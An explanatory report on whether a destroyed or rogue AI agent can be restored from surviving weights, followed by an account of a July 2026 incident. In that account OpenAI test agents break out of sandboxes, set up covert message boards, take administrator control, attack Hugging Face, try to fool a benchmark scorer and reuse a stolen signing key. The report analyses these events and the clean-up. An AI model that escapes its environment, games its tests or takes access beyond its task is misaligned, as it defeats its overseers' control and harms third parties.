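# Whether a Destroyed AI Agent Can Be Restored from Surviving Copies of Its Weights

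## What an AI agent is made of, and what restoring one could mean

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, carries out a series of actions toward some goal. It may read files, run code, send messages or spend money. The core of the model is its weights, the numbers that come out of training and determine how the model turns input into output. The agent also depends on the ordinary software around the weights and on stored notes, accounts and machines. When people shut down an agent that has slipped its operator's control (a "rogue" agent), they may wipe the notes, close the accounts and switch off the machines while copies of the weights stay in circulation. Whether someone with such a copy could bring the agent back depends on what each part contained.

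A hypothetical example helps distinguish the parts of an agent. This agent runs on a copy of the weights of a large open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. It keeps a folder of notes, uses an email account and controls a crypto wallet. It has run on a rented server for three months, has exchanged messages with a few dozen people and has several unfinished tasks.

### The parts of the imagined agent

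| Part | What it does | Rough size | Who can delete or revoke it | Can someone copy it unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn input into output | Over a terabyte for the largest open models | Each holder, for that holder's copy only | Yes, once they are public |
| Harness | Gives the model tools, runs it in a loop, feeds it instructions and memory | Small next to the weights | Each holder; in practice nobody, if it is public | Yes |
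| Persona file | Tells the model who it is and how to behave | A page or two of text | Whoever controls the machine or a backup | Yes |
| Memory | Holds facts, contacts, plans and records of unfinished work | Probably a few megabytes | Whoever controls the machine or a backup | Yes |
| Credentials | Open accounts, computers and the wallet | A few kilobytes | The issuer can revoke most of them | Yes, though using them often leaves a log entry |
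| Funds | Pay for computing and services | A ledger balance, plus a key of 32 bytes | Nobody can revoke the key; a key holder can move the money | The key, yes; the money, no |
| Computers | Run all of the above | One server or more | The owner or hosting company | The hardware, no; the contents of its disk, yes |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, according to its *Kimi K3* model card. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per parameter. Nobody can recall such a file once it has been released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists quick, irreversible spread and the difficulty of tracking copies among the problems of governing open models. A surviving copy may still be the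 wrong one, because each saved version of a model's weights is a separate checkpoint and a model family may have many.

Weights on a disk do nothing until a program runs them. For an agent, that program is called the harness, or scaffold. An instance is one running copy of a model in a harness. The imagined agent might use OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people host on their own machines. Bau Lab, a university research group, describes the scaffold in *OpenClaw AI Agents* as a set of text files and conventions that give a language model a lasting identity, memory and abilities. It also reports that its agents install tools and fix bugs as they work. A server that has hosted an agent for three months therefore differs from a fresh installation, and those differences can be lost with the server even though the harness is public.

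OpenClaw's persona file template, *SOUL.md*, is about 1.6 kilobytes, roughly a billionth of the size of Kimi K3's weights. It sets out tone and boundaries. Its passage on continuity begins "Each session, you wake up fresh" and then describes the model's files as its memory.

Those memory files are also plain text. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a curated long-term file and a set of daily notes. The harness loads the long-term file at the start of a session, along with, normally, only today's and yesterday's notes. The model can search the older ones. Before the harness summarizes a long conversation, it prompts the model to save anything important to disk. Anything the model doesn't save survives only in the summary and in any transcript the harness keeps. The memory, persona file and records of unfinished work make up the agent's state, which is everything it has stored outside its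 weights.

Wiping an agent's state from one machine is easy. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, a guide to running OpenClaw agents in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), warns that destroying the sandbox permanently deletes the persona and memory files unless somebody has backed them up. Many owners will have a backup, since OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* recommends keeping the workspace folder in a private repository so that the owner can recover it.

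The same documentation places credentials (passwords, tokens and cryptographic keys) outside that folder and advises owners to keep secrets out of the backup. A backup may therefore contain everything the agent wrote down but none of its credentials. But the credentials are ordinary files, and OpenClaw lists keys and login tokens among the things an owner can move to a new computer. Deleting such a file does not cancel the key inside it. The email provider has to cancel the key to the email account, and the hosting company has to cancel the key to the server.

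No company has that role for the wallet. Its coins are entries in a public ledger, and the wallet is little more than a private key that authorizes payments. Authorities who obtain the key can move the money, and the issuers of some tokens can freeze a balance. If every copy of the key is lost, the balance stays on the ledger but nobody can spend it, even someone who has the agent's weights.

### Why frozen weights hold no later experience

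Training sets a model's weights. Every leading model in use is frozen at its last training checkpoint, according to *TFGN* (2026), a paper on adding knowledge to trained models. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes how providers do update their models, but centrally and every few weeks or months, not after each interaction. A copy downloaded before an update does not receive it.

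During a session the model does pick up information, because each word it produces depends on all the text in front of it, known as the context. It loses that information when the session ends, which *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) compares to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person keeps old memories but forms no new ones. A harness works around this by saving notes and loading them in the next session. According to OpenClaw's documentation, "there is no hidden state" beyond what is saved to disk.

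Each output of the agent is a function $f(\theta, c, r)$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $c$ is the context (instructions, memory files, incoming messages) and $r$ is the random draw the software uses to pick among likely next words. The weights never change during the agent's life, while the context changes constantly.

Suppose two agents, A and B, start from the same checkpoint. A supplier writes to A, which saves the address, but never writes to B. After three months the agents' memory folders differ a great deal, while their weights are still identical. Any method for extracting the supplier's address from A's weights would have to work equally well on B's, and B never had the address. The agents differ only because of their inputs, their stored state and chance, so the weights alone cannot yield A's contacts, plans or passwords. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*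 (2025) makes the related point that several agents can run on one model, and an observer may find it hard to tell them apart or to tell an agent from the model beneath it.

The weights shaped what A did, so a new instance in a similar situation may well come up with a similar plan. But it will have no record of whom A had contacted, what they replied or how far the work had got. If software generated the wallet key at random after the checkpoint was final, the weights don't help in guessing it, and there are about $2^{256}$ possibilities.

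A running model also holds information outside its weights and files. As it reads a conversation, it computes internal vectors for every token (a word or piece of a word) and keeps them in working memory, where later steps draw on them. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) count the resulting links in Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model. By the 101st token, each prediction draws on 64,000 links, each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. These vectors are lost when the instance stops, but running the same weights over the same transcript will produce practically the same vectors again, so recovering them depends on whether the transcript survived.

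The argument fails if somebody later trained the agent's experience into the weights, as *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) did with twenty facts in small open models. Even then, only the retrained checkpoint would contain that experience.

### Restoring, re-creating and succeeding

The question "Can it be restored?" combines three questions, about danger, character and continuity. The parts in the table affect the answer to each one differently.

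Someone worried about danger wants to know whether the same harm could happen again. Much of the imagined agent's danger came from skills, such as writing code or persuading people, that are stored largely in the weights. A new instance would have the same skills, possibly with fewer restraints. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The rest of the danger came from access to an email account, money and correspondents who trusted the agent, all of which a new instance would have to acquire again. The danger could also return without these weights, because a different model of similar ability might cause the same harm.

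It is less clear which part of an agent holds its character. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least the company's lifetime. It wrote that each Claude model has "a unique character" and that it wanted to be able to make past models available again. This implies that the weights preserve character. The designers of Ada, an agent described in *Measuring What Persists* (2026), put its character in text instead. Ada runs on one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, whose weights the designers leave unchanged. In every session, the harness supplies a document with a fixed identity statement, eleven values and a description of Ada's voice, plus sample replies from earlier sessions. The designers consider this arrangement independent of any particular model.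 Both views are probably partly right, because training gives a model its default manner and a persona file changes it. If so, the same weights without the old persona file would produce an agent that resembles the original, but how closely would have to be tested case by case.

Continuity requires that the agent come back with its own history and access, able to answer last week's email from the same account. Behaving like the original does not establish this. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark that scores how faithfully an agent keeps to its declared identity, explicitly does not treat a good score as proof that two runs belong to the same agent in the security sense. Even a full copy of the state does not settle whether a restored agent is the original, because somebody could start the copy on two servers at once, and both instances would have the same claim.

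Restoring an agent means bringing it back with its state and its access. Re-creating it means running the same weights as a new agent that behaves like the old one but lacks both. A successor is any later agent that takes up the destroyed agent's work, whether or not it runs on the same weights. An accomplice with a backup of the imagined agent's folder and a working email token can restore it. A stranger who downloads the same model and writes a similar persona file has re-created it. An agent on another model that finds the half-finished work and continues it is a successor. Some cases will be mixed, such as a backup that has the memory but no working credentials.

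### Two opposed answers

People who write about AI risk management tend to hold that a model can never be retired once its weights are out of the developer's reach. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains that after a release or a leak, the developer no longer controls the model or its use, and so cannot decommission it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) extends this to systems that others build on those weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that copying and modification outside controlled environments make misuse harder to prevent and trace. In the case of the imagined agent, the weights cost the most to make and are still available, the harness is free, and a persona file takes an afternoon to write. Shutting down one server therefore removes only one instance,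 and others with suitable hardware can start the agent again.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, begin from the other end. They count identity, memory and the agent's own code as the agent, and treat the model, the harness and the server as replaceable. An agent without its state is then gone, and a later one on the same weights is new. The philosopher David Chalmers arrives somewhere close by a different route. In Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*|

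He argues that users talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model. Beckmann and Butlin report his reasons for ruling out the model: it is an abstraction, it does not change during a conversation as an instance does, and its behavior varies so much between contexts that no single description fits.

Philosophers disagree about this. Beckmann and Butlin also report an objection from Jonathan Birch, who finds too little connection between one step of a conversation and the next for anything to persist. If he is right, there was never a continuing agent to restore. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the internal vectors supply that connection, and they favour identifying the individual with the model as it runs in a single conversation rather than with Chalmers's thread. But they also take seriously a "model-persona" view, which ties the individual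 to a persona of the model. If that view is right, running the same weights with the same persona comes much closer to restoring the agent than the word "new" suggests.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two camps are discussing different things. The risk documents are about models and systems that others build later, which need not count as the old agent restored. Zhao and Zhao do not suggest that a new agent on old weights would be harmless. Still, each answer has a weakness. "It can never be decommissioned" leaves out the fact that a fresh instance lacks the old agent's access, and the imagined agent's email account and money were a large part of the problem. "Without its state it is gone" holds only if the state really is gone. Eradication means ending every running instance and removing the agent's state and access, but the state and the keys are small enough to fit on a memory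 stick.

Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that their safeguards against two copies acting at once work only on copies that cooperate, and do not cover a detached copy with working credentials. The services that such a copy uses have to stop it, for instance by revoking its credentials. For the imagined agent, the email provider must cancel the tokens even after every known file has been deleted, and somebody must move the money out of the wallet, because nobody can cancel the wallet's key.

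## OpenAI's test agents rebuilt their message board after it was erased

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A few days earlier, OpenAI had rebuilt an internal server where its agents had been leaving notes for one another. The rebuild erased the notes, but within about a day of the tests' restart, new agents had set up another message board by a different method. Because the rebuild removed the notes but not the models, the episode is close to an experiment on what weights alone can restore.

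Unlike the imagined agent of the previous section, each of these agents was an instance that worked on one task for hours or days and then stopped, so there was no single, lasting agent to destroy and restore. The board gave many short-lived agents a shared memory, which OpenAI erased.

### The first board

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, many without internet access, and it intended agents on separate tasks to work alone. To provide the software packages they needed, the company gave them a shared login to its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial package store. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the message board to tasks whose files were missing or unreachable. On May 8, a training task pointed to online files that the agent could not reach. While looking for a way around the block, the agent happened to write a file into the store. On May 12, another agent,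 whose task lacked a data file, left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own, which the shared login allowed them to do without breaking in.

By May 26, agents had found a flaw in the store that let them reach the internet, and they shared the method on the board. On June 26, they gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring alert the next day led OpenAI's responders to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), a report on a conference talk by two OpenAI employees, adds that agents running different models and taking different tests could all use the board.

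### What the rebuild removed

On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the store. The next day responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover, took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. New test runs no longer received the shared login, and OpenAI had blocked the route agents had used to become administrators.

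According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI cleared the message board as an unintended side effect of rebuilding a server to repair it, and the leaders of the response did not yet understand that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI cleared the board, which makes the step sound deliberate.

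The comparison holds only if the new agents could not read the old notes. OpenAI told outside investigators that the new store started empty, and neither its account nor theirs describes a new agent reading an old note. But OpenAI's timeline mentions agents exchanging messages on a second copy of the store in mid-June and does not say what happened to those messages. In May, agents in an unrelated run had also created files and a small relay program on Hugging Face, where a rebuild at OpenAI could not erase them. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting these with the July break-in at Hugging Face.

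### The second board

The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organizations that OpenAI let into its offices. OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7, and the first agents in the investigators' data began running at about 21:00 UTC. By 17:00 the next day, some agents were again passing messages through the store.

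The board that most agents came to use began separately. An agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 found that it could create folders in the store without logging in. It spent about seven hours on its task and concluded that the task was impossible. By then it had also noticed the traces of many other agents in the store. "Could communicate via cache names!" reads a line of its reasoning. At about 23:00 it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. It did not know about the board that other agents had started some five hours before. (OpenAI dates the first write to the new board to 16:01, which fits this agent's first trial folder better than its first message.)

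Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

These numbers come from good but incomplete records. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, a dump of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. To see how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find each one in the transcripts. They traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a likely sender. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. There was so much material that they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes.

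*OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) collects the objections to these terms. OpenAI set the scope, gave the investigators no access to the main model and, in Kahn's words, had not preserved about 10% of the logs. The investigators attributed the missing logs to transcripts that broke off early and to resets of the agents' machines, which wiped recent records. A bigger problem for comparing May with July is that the investigators saw only one transcript from before the wipe, so nearly everything known about the first board comes from OpenAI.

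### What happened when the coordinators stopped

About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it an encoded file of findings. In its reasoning, the new agent called PHASEONE10841 "my predecessor", and while it was active it issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. It was a successor in this report's sense, and the file let it start from where PHASEONE10841 had got to.

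Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. The investigators had identified eleven main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack, and all eleven were gone by early that day. Activity on the board fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the runs, because they had seen no agents discussing a time when many budgets would run out together, but they did not examine how the transcripts ended. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

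Losing the coordinators hindered the attack more than losing the notes had, but the board remained. On July 13 the remaining agents began signing messages cryptographically because one had mistakenly posted under another's name. They also regained administrator rights over the store through a new flaw. Later, another set of agents found the board and learned the signing method from its messages. They could read what earlier agents had worked out, whereas the agents of July 8 had to work it out again. On July 19 agents running a different model went further and used keys left in the store, as the next section describes.

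### What returned and what did not

| | Before the wipe | After the wipe |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking out other agents | From May 12, through files in the store | Returned by July 8, mainly through folder names |
| Cheating on tasks | Increased during training | Returned; agents worked out the answers within hours, then tried to fool the scorer |
| Internet access | From May 26, through a flaw in the store | Returned on July 8 |
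| Break-ins | Administrator control of the store | Returned, and spread to Hugging Face |
| Old messages | Almost eight weeks of them | Did not return |
| Old credentials | A shared login and administrator accounts | Did not return; agents found or stole new ones |

The agents resumed their earlier behavior but did not recover the records, as the argument about frozen weights would predict. They then had to find new access, and got new credentials from public leaks and from the systems they broke into.

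Smaller events on the second board show how readily agents on the same or similar models repeat one another's ideas. Two boards appeared about five hours apart, and the agent behind the more popular one had not seen the other. On July 9 an agent created a folder as its personal mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later a different agent did the same, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, and this time other agents took up the practice. Agents also seemed to understand messages that look too terse to follow. Wijk and colleagues suggest that they shared context simply because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. Even after losing every record, such agents tend to arrive at the same conventions.

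### The tasks and the harness also stayed

OpenAI had erased only the notes. When the tests restarted, the agents faced the same kind of tasks in much the same environment, with a shared package store, so the weights alone may not explain why they rebuilt the board.

The tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives a model a program with a known vulnerability and asks for a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Some of the vulnerabilities cannot be exploited to retrieve the flag. OpenAI found 198 tasks, 22% of the 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from those 198.

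If OpenAI counted each task once, that 93% represents at most 198 tasks, so the board discussed no more than about 213. At most about 15 of those were among the 700 tasks that some model had solved, so roughly 98% of the solvable tasks never came up. This is strong evidence that agents went to the board because they were stuck. Agents were also more likely to join when OpenAI let them reason more. Only 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the board.

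The agents' choice of target also depended on what they had read. Within hours of the board's start, they had worked out how to compute the flags. But they took the benchmark's paper to mean that a scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag, and most of those who joined the attack on Hugging Face were looking for details of this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their computed flags and passed. The weights alone would not have led them to Hugging Face, because they went there on a mistaken inference from the paper, which other agents then repeated on the board.

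### Some of the experience may have entered the weights

The case fits the frozen-weights argument even less well because OpenAI was training a new model while the first board existed. That unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, drove most of the July activity. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of its training to June 11 and notes that it could benefit from messages that earlier models had left.

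OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make whatever led to a high score more likely. If an agent finds a missing file through another agent's note and earns full marks, the adjustment strengthens the habit of looking for notes, along with everything else the agent did. OpenAI believes the habit began with legitimate training in which it gives some agents a tool for working together. Agents without the tool then found other ways to communicate. Often one agent had left a note as a memory aid, and another found it and realized that other agents were there.

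OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind Internal Model 1 and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level. The more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. So when the rebuilt store came online empty, the model may have kept a habit it had acquired partly through the old store.

The evidence suggests that the model kept no specific knowledge of the first board. PHASEONE10841 took hours to get from making folders to writing messages, and in its reasoning it treated the idea as new. Agents that found the board reacted with surprise: "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A model that remembered the first board would presumably have gone looking for it. This is weak evidence, because a model can act on something it has learned without spelling it out, and OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty passages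 of reasoning verbatim.

However, the agents' internet access suggests that the wipe removed their written instructions for getting online but left a rough version of the method in the model's weights. OpenAI reports that agents began using the package store to reach the internet while it was training Internal Model 1. The rebuilt store recorded three failed attempts to do so on July 6, before the tests had resumed. An attempt succeeded at 00:06 on July 8, about three hours after the first agents in the investigators' data had started. An agent that was already running before the rebuild could have made the failed attempts because it still had the idea in its context, but the quick success looks more like something the model had learned in training.

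The phrase "the weights stayed" may not be strictly accurate, because neither report states whether the agents before and after the wipe ran on the same checkpoint. If Willison's date is right, OpenAI had not begun training Internal Model 1 when agents on other models started the first board in May. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had shown a general tendency to improvise message boards since at least May. Other companies' agents have done it too. The habit seems to be common to a generation of models trained in similar ways. If so, destroying one checkpoint would not remove the habit, which could return without that checkpoint.

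### A second model joined, and some agents refused

About 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on Internal Model 1 and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI sells Sol to the public, but in these tests it ran without its usual safety filters. One Sol agent repeated a break-in that an Internal Model 1 agent had carried out first. Another took a stolen credential from the board and used it to read protected data. With the board in place, an agent could continue work without the weights of the model that had started that work.

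A search for agents that had used the main board returned 1,074 transcripts from Internal Model 1 and 122 from Sol. Neither report gives the number of agents that OpenAI launched on each model, so it is hard to tell from these counts how likely either model was to join, or how much more likely Internal Model 1 was than Sol.

Some agents on the same models chose differently. Wijk and colleagues describe one that identified the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and OpenAI quotes others that "walked away" from the board. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

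Messages from other agents could change what an agent did. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it might email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A different agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the email was never sent. Each message changed only the context, not the weights. So a new instance running a rogue agent's old weights could behave better or worse than the original, depending on what it reads.

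### The hundredfold effect of the harness

Nobody has published the runs that would separate these causes, such as one that gives the same impossible tasks to a checkpoint from before the first board, or one that gives Internal Model 1 only solvable tasks. OpenAI has since locked away that model's weights and told the investigators that even its own researchers could not use the model. But the company did deliberately vary one factor, the harness.

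After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. It compared the light, generic instructions it uses to test research models with the harness and system prompt (the standing text a developer places before every conversation) of its products. OpenAI says the tendency "can drop over 100x" with the product setup.

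The result is preliminary, and the word "can" suggests a best case. OpenAI's technical report attributes it in one place to the ChatGPT harness and in another to the harness of Codex, its coding agent. The report does not name the model tested, so the figure may not hold for Internal Model 1. The comparison also changes the harness and the prompt together, so it is unclear which one produced the effect. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how well safeguards work. Even if the true effect were ten times smaller, it would still be large.

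The finding is a bad sign for copies of the weights that people run in their own harnesses, because a model's good behavior in a company's product may depend heavily on instructions and software that do not come with the weights. Whoever holds the weights can leave these out or write instructions that encourage bad behavior. The other safeguards that OpenAI says would have flagged the July activity, including a second model that reviews risky actions and a monitor that reads agents' reasoning, do not come with the weights either. OpenAI runs them as separate systems, and a stranger would have no reason to rebuild them. OpenAI's test setup, with its minimal instructions and missing filters, is the closest available guide to how such a copy would behave, though a stranger's setup could be worse.

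However, a single copy on a stranger's server would lack much of what produced the July events. It would not have thousands of other agents working beside it, or a shared store where it could find them. It would also have less reason to look for a way out if its owner gave it ordinary work that it could finish. But an owner who wanted break-ins could ask for them, because the skill is in the weights.

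## A different model used the keys that earlier agents left behind

On July 19, 2026, six days after Hugging Face had locked out the agents attacking it, new agents took administrator control of OpenAI's package store, the internal server that held the message board. They ran on a model that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they got in with keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store. The opposite had happened when OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, because the models survived but their notes did not.

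### The key in the store

OpenAI briefly describes the new model as an internal one that it did not intend to release. The model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product, but had its own post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior.

During the attack on Hugging Face, on the morning of July 13, agents stole the key that the store uses to sign the credentials it issues, and used it to make themselves administrators. They left an encrypted copy of the key, the means to decrypt it, and code for making credentials in a part of the store that agents could read without logging in. On July 19, the new agents found these and issued themselves an administrator credential, which the store accepted.

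OpenAI does not say whether the earlier agents meant anyone to find these files. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report about an OpenAI agent that left notes "apparently for future versions of itself" on how agents could escape the company's constraints. Reuters could not establish a link between those notes and the July attack. The agents of July 13 could have left the keys without planning for later agents to find them. They had been sharing files with agents in other test runs for days, and any agent that found a key could use it.

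### Why the agents did not need a foothold

An intruder who wants to come back usually leaves something in the target, such as a hidden account or a small program that waits for instructions. The June agents had created administrator accounts in the store and installed plugins that let them run commands there. Defenders can find such a foothold, and rebuilding the server removes it, as happened with the June accounts and plugins.

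A signing key gives more durable access. When a user logs in, the store issues a credential that states the user's rights and is signed with the key. The store later checks that the signature is genuine, but this check cannot show who made it, so anyone with a copy of the key can write a credential with administrator rights. Canceling that credential achieves little, because the holder of the key can write another. The owner has to replace the key, which invalidates every credential signed with the old one.

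So the agents, as OpenAI notes, did not need to keep anything running in the store. All of the earlier agents could have stopped on July 13, and the file that gave access would still have been there on July 19. The signing key falls somewhere between the imagined agent's email token and its wallet's key. The owner can replace the signing key, unlike the wallet's key, but has no reason to before learning of the theft. OpenAI's first alert about this activity came on July 19.

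Wiping the store a second time would not have been enough either. OpenAI later found that agents in an earlier run had copied a signing key to an outside site and used another company's storage service as a staging area.

### How much the leftovers helped

The leftover files probably saved the new agents several days. The first test agents after the rebuild started on the evening of July 7, and none became an administrator of the store until the morning of July 13, about five and a half days later. Some had tried on July 9 and failed. The July 19 agents got the same rights from files that were already there.

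But they might have managed without the files. OpenAI's responders did not close the flaw behind the July 13 theft until the early hours of July 20, so a capable agent might have found it again. And in a separate test run on July 19, agents took control of the machine underneath their sandbox through a recently published flaw in its operating system, which did not require the old keys.

OpenAI's account does not clearly separate the consequences of the two runs, so it would be wrong to attribute all of them to the leftover key. By the end of the day, agents had administrator control of a cluster of research machines. They could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

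*AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a November newsletter, quotes a later disclosure by OpenAI that five agents had built on the work of others. They ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Five is a very small group for a takeover of this size. About 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the targets and models differed, so the numbers don't measure how much work was saved by using what earlier agents left behind.

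Nobody outside OpenAI has checked this part of the story as outsiders checked the week before. The outside investigation published by METR (2026) excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. Forlini adds that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave its agents. The omission matters because a similar prompt could explain much of the similarity between the two groups of agents.

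### Successors without the same weights or aims

The July 19 agents were, at least loosely, successors to the earlier ones, because they took over access the earlier agents had gained and used it for a similar task. They didn't have the earlier agents' weights. As far as OpenAI's account shows, they didn't have their memory either, meaning a record of what those agents had done and why.

The code is a partial exception. The program for making credentials contains something the earlier agents had worked out, and a new agent can run it without working that out again, so it counts as a very small piece of the earlier agents' state. The new agents may also have read the message board, which was still in the store and which responders didn't disable until the next day.

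OpenAI's report mentions the recovered keys and code, but doesn't say that the new agents read the old board or decided to carry on anyone's plan. Fast Company Middle East goes much further, saying that they discovered the board and "decided to continue the conspiracy". OpenAI hasn't published any of these agents' reasoning, which would be the best evidence of what they were trying to do.

The limited evidence suggests that the new agents were pursuing their own test. OpenAI traced the alert of July 19 to a run of ExploitGym, the same benchmark the earlier agents had been taking. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents solved an assigned challenge at 17:34 UTC that day, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs. They had retrieved grading code, and the Hugging Face attackers had also looked for details of the scorer. Both groups may have looked for this information because they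 could not see how their test was scored, which is a simpler explanation than one group passing its purpose to the next.

There is also little reason to think that the two groups shared a character, since even models from one family can behave very differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results from an evaluation that the company built after the Hugging Face incident. The evaluation tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task stays within the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, the released relative of the July 19 model, did so 0% of the time. OpenAI wrote the test and had by then added training against this sort of behavior, so the result may make the model look better behaved than it is. OpenAI has not published a score for the July 19 model. Still, one member of the family took over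 a cluster, while another stayed within the authorized target throughout a test designed to tempt it further. Their different post-training is a plausible reason.

OpenAI trained both groups' models, probably with many of the same methods, so both may have learned to use other agents' files. Another company's model might have ignored the files. But other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing.

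### The clean-up, step by step

The first alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. The table lists the steps that came next, according to OpenAI. The last column shows whether each step would be possible if the agents ran on weights held by a stranger.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What this removed | Possible against a stranger's copy? |
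|---|---|---|---|
| July 19–20 | Stopped the running ExploitGym tests and blocked new ones | Instances, and the task that had set them off | Only with the help of whoever owns the computers |
| July 20 | Ended six workloads that agents had created | Computing the agents had taken for themselves | Yes, on the victim's own systems |
| July 20 | Disabled 311 repositories used as message boards | Shared memory | Yes, unless the notes are on the stranger's disk |
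| July 20 | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Access | Yes |
| From July 20 | Cut the test environment off from the store, and started rebuilding the cluster, database and storage | Leftover files, remaining footholds and the place where agents met | Yes, on the victim's own systems |
| By July 23 | Shut down workloads using the research model's family and locked the weights | Instances and weights | No |
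| July 25 | Stopped training and running the research model and its derivatives | Instances of related models, and further training | No |
| July 29 | Found and shut down one more checkpoint | An instance that the earlier steps had missed | No |
| Not dated | Moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies elsewhere | Remaining copies of the weights within reach | No |

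Deleting the 22 accounts did little by itself, because an agent with the signing key could have made itself an administrator again within minutes. Preventing that required either replacing the key or cutting off all access to the store. OpenAI did the second by blocking the test environment's access and later removing the store from that environment. Its report does not mention replacing the signing key or the 956 secrets that agents had read, although the company very likely did so.

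The agents of July 19 had found usable leftovers while working on much the same task as the agents that left them. When OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test, it took away the task as well as the leftovers. The task is not among the parts of the imagined agent.

OpenAI quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1, but the new agents ran on a different model, so locking those weights a week earlier would not have kept the new agents out of the store. Locking them before July 13 would have mattered, because agents running on Internal Model 1 took part in stealing the key. OpenAI does not say whether it also locked the weights of the July 19 model, and it later released another member of the Astra family.

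### "The weights" were many files

By July 23, people at OpenAI had reported that every workload using the family of research models was shut down. Two days later, the company stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) related to the main research model. So either some work had continued past July 23, or the earlier shutdown had covered only certain kinds of workload. On July 29, somebody found another checkpoint from the same family still in service.

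OpenAI describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic", which probably explains the delay in finding it. A search for running models starts with the busy ones, so a checkpoint that answers a few requests a day is easy to overlook, and one that is only stored on a disk produces no traffic at all. Developers save checkpoints repeatedly during training, in case a run fails or they want to compare versions, and researchers copy them to wherever they need them. OpenAI removed copies from what it calls their original research locations. Although it had the logs, the storage and the cooperation of its own staff, its responders needed six more days after July 23 to find this checkpoint.

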